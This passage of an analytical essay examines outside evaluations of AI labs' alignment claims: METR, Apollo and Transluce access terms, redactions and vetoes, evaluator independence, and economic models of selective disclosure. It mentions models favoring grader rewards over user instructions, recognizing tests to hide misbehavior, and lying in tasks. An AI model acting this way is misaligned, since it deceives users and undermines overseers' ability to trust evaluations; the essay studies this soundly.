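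The count rose from three to four without any new misbehavior, so the first search had caught at most 75% of the incidents. Nobody reading the original figure could have known this, and apparently Anthropic didn't either. Any company's incident count has the same weakness, because it depends on how thoroughly someone looked.

Anthropic itself found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR. A second internal search might have found it anyway, but METR's involvement gave Anthropic a reason to go through its records again. An evaluator doesn't need to be especially skilled to provide that benefit. Finding one more incident also doesn't show how many remain undiscovered.

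The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how working on site can improve the evidence. METR and Redwood asked OpenAI's staff how they had compiled the data, then requested a more complete set of transcripts to fill some of the gaps. Outside evaluators can make the same requests, but Charnock and colleagues expect the process to be easier on site, particularly when the material is sensitive. Evaluators on site can also compare what the company says with what its staff do.

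That investigation also had serious limits. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR may face a similar difficulty with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, since even a team with full access to the records could read only a small fraction of them without enough people or good enough tools.

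Evaluators with access to several checkpoints can see how a model changes during training. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor what a grader would reward over a user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A single score for the released model could show that the problem existed but not that training was making it worse. The trend is more useful to the company because it suggests where to look for the cause.

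Inside access can also help an evaluator judge how a company responds to bad results. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Two companies could publish the same 2% failure rate even if one investigated every failure and the other ignored them. An evaluator who can follow internal decisions has a chance of telling the two companies apart.

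Access alone does not guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Embedded evaluations may be especially hard to repeat, since outsiders who doubt the conclusions usually can't examine the same records. Apollo Research warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

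OpenAI's November pilots have produced little evidence so far. As of late November, METR's public list of its work included no results from its pilot. Transluce was not due to start until early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027. Any effect the pilots have on how OpenAI tests its models or which scores it publishes will take longer to appear.

An early example of an evaluation inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used what METR calls high access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain, because much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

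## Who pays the evaluators and decides what they may publish?

Donors pay for METR's work, while some other evaluators accept money from the companies they test. Either way, the company decides which of its secrets the evaluator may publish. Until recently, a company could sometimes block an entire report, and Anthropic could still have blocked a review that METR published in October 2026.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

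Evaluators who work with confidential material normally sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies have good reasons to want one, because a careless report could help a rival train a better model or a criminal get past a safety filter. But a company can also use the agreement to hide an embarrassing result, so readers need to know what it stops evaluators from publishing.

Anthropic had a veto, the strongest form of control, over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR, and they expected different terms in future. Under the newer terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended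 heavily on the missing material.

In METR's pilot with four companies, each company had to approve any non-public information about itself before METR could publish it, but no company had the right to approve the final report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response.

The pilot also let companies leave without the public knowing. A participant could withdraw for any reason until it approved its first piece of non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR privately wrote about it and left, the public would have seen the same report on four companies.

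Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that a training run had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to a summary of the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The rule makes sense because one engineer may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information that people rarely write down.

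OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence too, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. That limit may be hard to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavorable finding will often be confidential and OpenAI could honestly give that as its reason.

Transluce has agreed not to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. If it found that a public model deceived users in 2% of tests and an internal model did so in 10%, it could publish only the 2% figure. OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep unreleased models secret, but the restriction covers the models outsiders know least about.

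Apollo Research considers "meta-transparency" essential, meaning that OpenAI lets it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the scope, but they learned of the dispute less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, when there was still time to fix it.

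### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Five METR reviews show how terms like these have worked in practice.

| Review | Subject | Non-public evidence METR saw | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, staff interviews | Review before publication; made no changes | Risk low; some reasoning overconfident |
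| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Not stated in METR's summary | Risk very low; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Additional internal material | Not stated in METR's summary | Risk very low; evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction; used neither | Risk low; evidence far from adequate |
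| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Risk low; warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all five times. A reader who counted only the verdicts would miss how much METR's opinion of the supporting evidence fell between the first review and the fourth.

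METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the models to keep bad intentions out of their chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it could tell readers about this correction.

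METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies in the only interview it completed before publishing, but one interview is weak evidence that a company's answers are accurate.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR read the text with and without them, and found the redactions small and the stated reasons for them fair. Anthropic followed METR's recommendation to summarize some of the redacted information about how the models differed in capability. This kind of review is useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

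Cooperation of this kind can improve a report but keep readers from seeing how many faults the original had. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. In March and May 2026, METR solved this by publishing two reviews each time, one of the original report and one of a revised version, and telling readers to rely on the first.

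For the March review, METR (2026) had a version of Anthropic's report that included five non-public passages. METR noted some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Part of its confidence that the risk was very low came from evidence outside the report. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

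By May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests supported the conclusion, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR said it would likely have disagreed based on the report alone. The report used a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

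### The October 2026 review

The fourth review matters most for alignment scores because it concerned Anthropic's case that its models were not dangerously misaligned. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" as their best guess for July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

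They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. A method that gives a reassuring answer whether the risk is low or high provides little evidence that the risk is low. The argument then depends on the models' limited capabilities, and the next models will be more capable.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the redactions, whatever their purpose, made the company look better. METR could not describe the examples, but it could tell readers that they weakened the case for Anthropic's monitoring, which is most of what readers need to know to correct for the omission.

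Anthropic could have blocked all of this from being published but did not. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, and changed none of its conclusions. This is decent evidence that Anthropic will tolerate harsh criticism. It is weaker evidence of how often companies use vetoes, because outsiders can't read the reviews that companies have vetoed.

### What Anthropic removed in November

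The November review came with a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor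 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but it omitted the uncertainty, which was the important part because the figure was so close to a round number. The same could happen with an alignment score if a company reported that its model misbehaved in "under 2%" of tests without disclosing that the estimate was 1.97% with a wide margin of error.

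Anthropic said it had redacted evidence from the accompanying study to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable motive, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it could justify withholding nearly any good evidence about why research is going faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing and have to trust METR about the rest.

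### How blocked reviews skew the record

If a company commissions ten reviews, four of them adverse, and blocks two of the adverse ones, the public sees an adverse share of 25% (two of eight) instead of 40% (four of ten). This is selective disclosure again, applied to whole reviews rather than single tests.

Suppose evaluators announce each review when they start it, and say so if the company blocks it. If the company blocks two of ten reviews, and two of the eight published are adverse, readers can work out that the adverse share of all ten is between 20% and 40%. Most would guess the higher figure, because a company has little reason to block praise. The blocked reviews stay secret, but blocking them no longer helps the company much. This doesn't work if an evaluator withdraws without saying so, because readers can't count a review they never heard of.

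Readers can similarly learn from statements about redactions when the visible evidence in a single report is a poor guide to what the evaluator saw. Lists of declined requests, like the one Transluce plans to publish, also cover evidence the evaluator never saw.

None of this helps if evaluators censor themselves. If they softened two of the four adverse reviews to stay on good terms with the company, the company would have nothing to block or redact. Readers would see two adverse reviews out of ten, and that 20% rate would make the record look even better than it did with the veto.

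METR has been unusually open about this pressure. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this affected the design of its pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Careful researchers often drop weak claims, but METR may not have been as quick to drop one that flattered a company. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these considerations.

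Cotra thinks the best protection is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. If evaluators announced only their verdicts, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. She says METR's report on the Hugging Face hack came fairly close to this ideal, although it did not include METR's prompts or code.

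### A company that reported on itself

Companies sometimes disclose problems they could have hidden. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous uses of its models had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the gap also led the company to raise its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The gap concerned misuse rather than alignment, but it still reflected badly on Anthropic.

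Companies sometimes report unflattering results about themselves. We can't infer from one disclosure what share of their unflattering results they publish, because we would also need to know how many remain unpublished.

### Payments, free tokens and a $5 billion offer

OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers in money or free use of its models. Some testers decline, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. But a tester who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company.

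METR does not charge AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations. It was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. However, it accepts free access and tokens (the units in which companies bill for the use of their models) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Large tests of the best models are expensive, so this is a real subsidy. Access matters even more than the subsidy, because a rich donor could pay for the tokens but could not supply an unreleased model.

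Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team fits the financial part of that description well. Accenture's independence is less clear. In December 2025, it and Anthropic set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has a product that is easier to sell if customers trust Claude.

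OpenAI's evaluators have commercial ties too. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product, Watcher. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a firm that knows a company may want to buy it has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with that company.

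### Friends, housemates and former colleagues

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the company. Gyges bases the last point partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks many of the METR staff who deal with Anthropic would fail that standard.

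People also move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR. This seems hard to avoid in a young field, since few people outside the companies have learned how to evaluate the most advanced models. Accounting had the same problem and dealt with it through waiting periods and rules on conflicts of interest.

Other critics point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long put money and people into AI safety. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both major donors to work on AI risk, and many researchers at the companies and the evaluators know each other through the movement. Some critics conclude that evaluators from this circle will go easy on Anthropic, while others expect them to exaggerate the dangers of AI. METR's reviews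 are mild evidence against both ideas, because METR agreed each time that catastrophic risk was low but harshly criticized some of Anthropic's evidence.

Gyges's point about authority is stronger because it would hold even if nobody at METR had friends at Anthropic. Confidentiality also weakens the checks inside METR. METR limits its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it by codename (METR, 2026). This protects the companies' secrets, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice if one of those researchers is being too generous.

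### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Contact with evaluators can also be risky for employees. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and accused them of sharing information with METR. They dispute this. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right, because most of the evidence would be the confidential material at issue.

A company must be able to punish employees who leak its secrets. But evaluators have to learn things the company might prefer to keep private, and employees who answer their questions frankly may not know what they are allowed to say. If the three dismissed employees broke the rules, OpenAI needs to show its remaining staff which conversations with METR are still allowed. If they did not, the dismissals are much more troubling, because other employees will have learned to avoid evaluators even when the rules permit contact. Either way, staff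 need a written rule that says what they may tell an evaluator without asking first.

### What happened in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The law required certain industrial plants to get a pollution audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

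Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from smokestacks. When the researchers had independent teams measure the same pollution, 59% of plants exceeded it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Under these rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

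Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem had much more to do with incentives than with a few dishonest individuals. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A smokestack emits a definite amount of dust, which a second technician can measure, but a second evaluator who disagrees with METR about a model's alignment may just have a different opinion. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and only a handful of organizations can do this work today. There is also no sign that AI evaluators are inventing results as the Gujarat auditors did.

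A central fund would help most with evaluators that take money from the companies. It would change little for METR, which depends on the companies for access rather than money. Assigning evaluators at random would address that dependence more directly, because a company that disliked a harsh review could no longer pick a different evaluator next time.

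## Can scores that outsiders cannot check reward better alignment?

Scores that outsiders cannot check can in theory reward better alignment, but the effect may be weak, and under some conditions they reward worse alignment. If customers, investors and regulators favor companies with better scores, they reward anything that raises a score, which includes better alignment but also easier scenarios, lenient judges and models that recognize tests. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly in markets for used cars, repairs and workers. Their models help show when a seller's claims about quality are informative.

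### Why better alignment may not pay

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Put into dollars, his example has used cars worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers, so every car should change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all the cars must sell at one price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars leave the market, and the average value to buyers again falls below the price. The same happens at any price, so no cars sell.

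AI models sell because customers can see much of what they are paying for, such as speed and whether the code runs. But Akerlof's argument still applies to who gets rewarded for quality. Suppose ten equally popular companies look equally well aligned, and one of them spends $20 per customer on alignment work that customers would value at $30. Customers who can't tell which company improved can raise their estimate of the average by at most $3. All ten companies can then charge $3 more, and the one that did the work loses $17 per customer. It therefore has no financial incentive to do the work, though it may do it anyway because it cares about safety.

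Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, gave the name credence goods to goods whose quality the buyer never finds out. A used car is different, because its owner eventually learns whether it is a lemon. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and learn about a wine by drinking it. But a driver whose mechanic replaced a part often can't tell, even afterward, whether the old one was faulty.

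Alignment is partly a credence good. A user soon notices if an agent deletes the wrong files, but may never discover that it made up one number in a long report, and can't observe what it would do with an opportunity that hasn't come up yet.

### Cheap claims and costly signals

A company knows more than its customers about how well aligned its model is, and it could simply tell them. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry some information, but only in rough categories, which can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer.

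Suppose that true alignment is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A customer wants to give a model freedom equal to its alignment, while the company wants the model to have 10 points more. If customers believed exact figures, a company at 50 would report 60, so such figures can't be credible. The most the company can credibly tell customers is whether its model is above or below 30. A company at exactly 30 wants 40 points of freedom. Reporting "below 30" gets the model 15 points, the average for that group, and reporting "above 30" gets it 65. Both are 25 points from what the company wants, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company wanted 25 extra points or more, customers could learn nothing from its messages.

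A sender can reveal everything when its interests fully match the receiver's, but its messages are worthless when their interests are directly opposed, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. An AI company is somewhere in between. It shares its customers' interest in alignment because it doesn't want agents that sabotage its own research or cause a scandal. But it would nearly always like customers to trust its models more. If that were every company's only concern when publishing a score, each would choose whatever number raised trust the most.

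*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and fully verifiable claims as the two extremes of a continuum, and published alignment scores fall between them. A company that invented a result would risk lawsuits and whistleblowers, but it would risk much less by choosing easy test scenarios.

A claim can also be believable without a check if making it would take a worse company more money or effort. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer that pays 2 to workers it believes are productive and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education takes effort worth 0.5 to a productive worker and 1 to a less productive one. If the employer asks for 1.5 units, productive workers get the education because the extra 1 in pay is worth more than the 0.75 of effort, while less productive workers would need 1.5 of effort and so don't get it. The employer can therefore tell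 the two groups apart even if the education taught them nothing useful. If education took everyone the same effort, either both groups would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A company with a badly aligned model can print "2%" in a system card as easily as any other company, so the figure fails Spence's test. A longer system card isn't much better, because that company can hire writers too. Letting outsiders search the company's records and publish what they find comes closer to a real signal, since it is riskiest for a company with something to hide. But it is also risky for a company with valuable trade secrets, so a refusal is hard to interpret.

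### Apples in a box

Two papers from 1981 reached a much more optimistic conclusion about sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman imagined a seller whose box holds up to 100 apples. If the box is full, the seller will say so. Buyers will then assume that a seller who says nothing has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too. The same reasoning continues down to the empty box. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so he does best by disclosing everything.

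Companies would publish their alignment tests without a law if every missing result counted against them, but that requires claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. Anthropic's description of Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date is hard to verify for the same reason, unless the reader accepts Anthropic's audit as the definition of "most aligned".

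Buyers must also be able to tell that something is missing. In one version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a limited number of results. The salesman reports the best ones, and buyers assume that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one. Buyers can reason this way if they know that a company ran ten tests and published four, but not if they don't know whether it ran four tests or forty. Milgrom suggested modeling concealment by assuming that buyers can't verify the number of results, but left that for later work.

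Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't harm the business. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

Suppose that scores on an alignment test would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 across companies, and that a random half of the companies have run the test, but customers don't know which half. Even if customers reason perfectly, every tested company with a score below about 41 will keep quiet. The silent group then contains untested companies, which would average 50, and tested ones, which average about 21. Customers correctly value the whole group at about 41, so a company with a score of 30 gains by staying in it.

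The cutoff would fall to 24 if 90% of companies had run the test, and to zero, as with the apples, if customers knew that every company had run it. So a public list of the tests each company ran could force companies to publish many of their results, and the list is much easier to check than the results.

A company with a lot of data can also hide bad results less obviously. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who claims a somewhat inflated quality and publishes data that looks like honest evidence for that claim. A company passing off a 5% failure rate as 2% would omit just enough failures to reach 2% and publish the rest. Unflattering results in a system card are therefore weaker evidence of candor than they seem, although there is no sign that any AI company is doing this. The strategy works less well if some results clearly distinguish a good model from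 a bad one, such as a kind of sabotage that well-aligned models almost never attempt.

All these models assume suspicious readers, but real people are often too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players' beliefs about how the others would react were accurate on average. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) draws a similar lesson from recent experiments, which suggest that people correct for selective evidence, but not fully.

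Suppose every company has run the test and customers assume that any unreported score is 50, the average. Every company that scored below 50 then withholds its result. These companies average 25, so customers overrate them by 25 points. Feedback might teach customers to be more skeptical, but people who read system cards rarely find out what a missing result was.

### When honesty pays

A company that could inflate its score does better by reporting honestly if the chance of exposure times the loss from exposure is greater than the gain from inflating. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the chance of exposure must be above 10%. An auditor who checked one release in five and caught half the inflated scores they checked would expose 10% of inflated scores, which would only make the company indifferent between honesty and inflation.

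This calculation assumes that the company keeps the gain even if it is caught, that it cares only about the average outcome, and that honest companies are never wrongly discredited. If critics wrongly discredit 5% of honest scores, and the company loses as much when that happens, only the extra risk from inflating deters it, so the chance of exposing an inflated score must exceed 15%. Critics could wrongly discredit an honest alignment score because two competent tests can give different results.

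How much a company loses from exposure also depends on what it did. It might lose 100 for inventing a result but only 5 for using gentle test scenarios, because it can defend those as reasonable. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain exposure won't deter the company. So the threat of exposure works much better against fabrication than against favorable test design.

A company will also ignore costs that fall on others. Akerlof pointed out that dishonest sellers hurt honest ones by driving buyers away from the whole market. If one inflated score made customers distrust every company's scores, honest rivals would bear part of the damage.

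### What selecting on a score does to alignment

Honest reporting doesn't remove distortions the company doesn't know about, such as a model recognizing tests without showing it. The effect of rewarding high scores then depends on how the remaining distortion relates to true alignment.

Let a model's reported score be *s* = *a* + *d*, where *a* is its true alignment, *d* is the distortion, and higher numbers are better. Suppose that the average alignment of models with a given score rises or falls along a straight line as the score rises. If customers choose models that score one point above average, the expected alignment of those models differs from the average by

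Cov(*a*, *s*) / Var(*s*).

This is the slope of the line that best predicts alignment from the score. Variance (Var) measures how spread out a quantity is. Covariance (Cov) is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Because *s* = *a* + *d*, the top of the fraction equals Var(*a*) + Cov(*a*, *d*), and the bottom equals Var(*a*) + Var(*d*) + 2 Cov(*a*, *d*).

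Now suppose that alignment has a variance of 1 and distortion a variance of 3.

| Cov(*a*, *d*) | Cov(*a*, *s*) | Var(*s*) | Change in alignment per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

With a covariance of 0, distortion inflates the scores of good and bad models alike, so selecting by score still favors better-aligned models, but only weakly. A model that scores 4 points above average is probably about 1 point better aligned, and the other 3 points are distortion. Milgrom analyzed a similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the prize is worth. Sensible bidders lower their bids to allow for this. A sensible customer would likewise discount the top model's lead on a leaderboard, in this example by three quarters.

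When the covariance is −1, distortion falls by one point, on average, for each extra point of alignment. These changes cancel out in the score, so a customer who chooses by score does no better than one who chooses at random.

With a covariance of −1.5, the distortion more than cancels the alignment. A model that scores 2 points above average is probably 1 point worse aligned than average. Rewarding high scores therefore favors worse-aligned models, and stronger selection worsens alignment further.

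Evaluation awareness is one reason to expect a negative covariance. A badly aligned model gains more from recognizing a test because it has more bad behavior to hide. But that wouldn't necessarily reverse the ranking. If every model hid half of its misbehavior, the worse models would still get worse scores. If every model hid all of it, the score would carry no information, as with a covariance of −1. The ranking would reverse only if the worse models hid a larger share of their misbehavior, or if their makers did more to inflate their scores.

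Higher scores could indicate worse alignment when companies must divide limited effort between alignment work and doing well on familiar tests. Suppose a company has 10 units of effort. Each unit put into alignment work adds 1 point to both true alignment and the score, while each unit put into the tests adds 1.5 points to the score without improving alignment. A company that puts everything into alignment scores 10, and one that puts everything into the tests scores 15. High scores are therefore a sign of worse alignment if companies differ mainly in how they divide their effort, but a sign of better alignment if they differ mainly in total effort, since the companies with the largest safety teams may do best at both.

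We don't know which of these is closer to the truth. Measuring the covariance would require a trustworthy measure of true alignment, which would make the score unnecessary.

The formula describes averages, so individual models can be exceptions. It also assumes that customers choose by score alone and that the variance of the distortion stays the same once they start. The second assumption is doubtful, because companies respond to rewards. If they all began preparing for the test and the variance rose from 3 to 9, the gain per point would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 even with no covariance. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

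### Would reputation, incidents or experience keep scores honest?

AI companies release several models a year and want to keep their customers, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations. Akerlof wrote that a brand name gives consumers a "means of retaliation", because they can stop buying. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain high quality for the sake of future profits.

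Reputation helps by increasing what a company loses if it is caught inflating a score. If lost trust raised that loss from 100 to 300, a 5% chance of exposure would be enough to deter inflation that gains the company 10. Repeated releases don't help by themselves, because the company can gain from inflating each time. With a 5% chance of exposure per release and a penalty of 100, it could expect to inflate about 20 scores before anyone caught it, for a total gain of 200. Customers also can't retaliate against inflation they never discover. And a company that thinks the next year or two will decide the AI race may not care much about its reputation after that.

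Later incidents could reveal that a score was false. Grossman observed that buyers can't easily verify how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can stand in for a guarantee of quality. An AI company could similarly promise to pay for the damage its agent causes. Suppose it claims that the agent causes $10,000 of damage in one task out of 10,000. If the claim is true, the promise costs an average of $1 per task. If the real rate is one in 1,000, it costs $10. The promise is a costly signal of the kind Spence described, because it costs less for a company with a better model. A company with an accurate score might still refuse, because insured customers may become careless and the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay.

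Without a warranty, single incidents are weak evidence against a score, because a low failure rate still allows for some failures. If the claimed rate is one failure in 10,000 tasks but the real rate is one in 1,000, a customer who runs 500 tasks will probably see no failures. If 1,000 such customers pooled their records, they would find about 500 failures instead of the expected 50, and the false claim would be obvious. Pooling records doesn't help with failures that nobody notices, and a single catastrophe would expose the score too late.

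Customers might also ignore the scores and rely on their own experience. This works well for common, visible failures. A firm that gives agents thousands of tasks can tell a 5% failure rate from a 2% rate, regardless of the scores in the system card. But customers respond only to the failures they catch. Suppose model A lies in 4% of tasks and users catch half of the lies, while model B lies in 6% and users catch a quarter. Users see lies in 2% of A's tasks and 1.5% of B's, so they prefer B even though it lies more. Experience is a better guide when users can check the work directly, such as by running the tests that an agent said it had passed.

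### Using an imperfect score inside the lab

The best case for these scores is that engineers inside a company can use them to find problems and compare training methods, regardless of how customers respond. The engineers know which tests they ran, can read the transcripts and can rerun anything that looks odd. They also have little reason to mislead each other about which method works better, and Crawford and Sobel found that messages are more informative when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer.

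Even a gain of 0.25 points of alignment per point of score is useful if testing takes few resources. If the formula still holds in every round, four rounds of development that each raise the score by 2 points through selection would raise true alignment by 2 points in total. Engineers can also improve the score by averaging several tests. Averaging three tests with unrelated distortions, each with a variance of 3, reduces the variance of the distortion to 1 and doubles the gain per point to 0.5. Averaging helps much less if the tests share a distortion, as they would if the model recognized all three as tests.

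Selecting for distortion is also a risk inside the company. A team that always keeps the training run with the best score may keep the one that taught the model to recognize tests. If a launch also depends on the score, the people who want to ship have a reason to inflate it, which puts their colleagues in much the same position as customers. A company that avoids these problems can get the engineering benefit without publishing anything, so that benefit gives customers no reason to choose the model with the best published score.

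## Do customers, investors and the labs respond to alignment findings?

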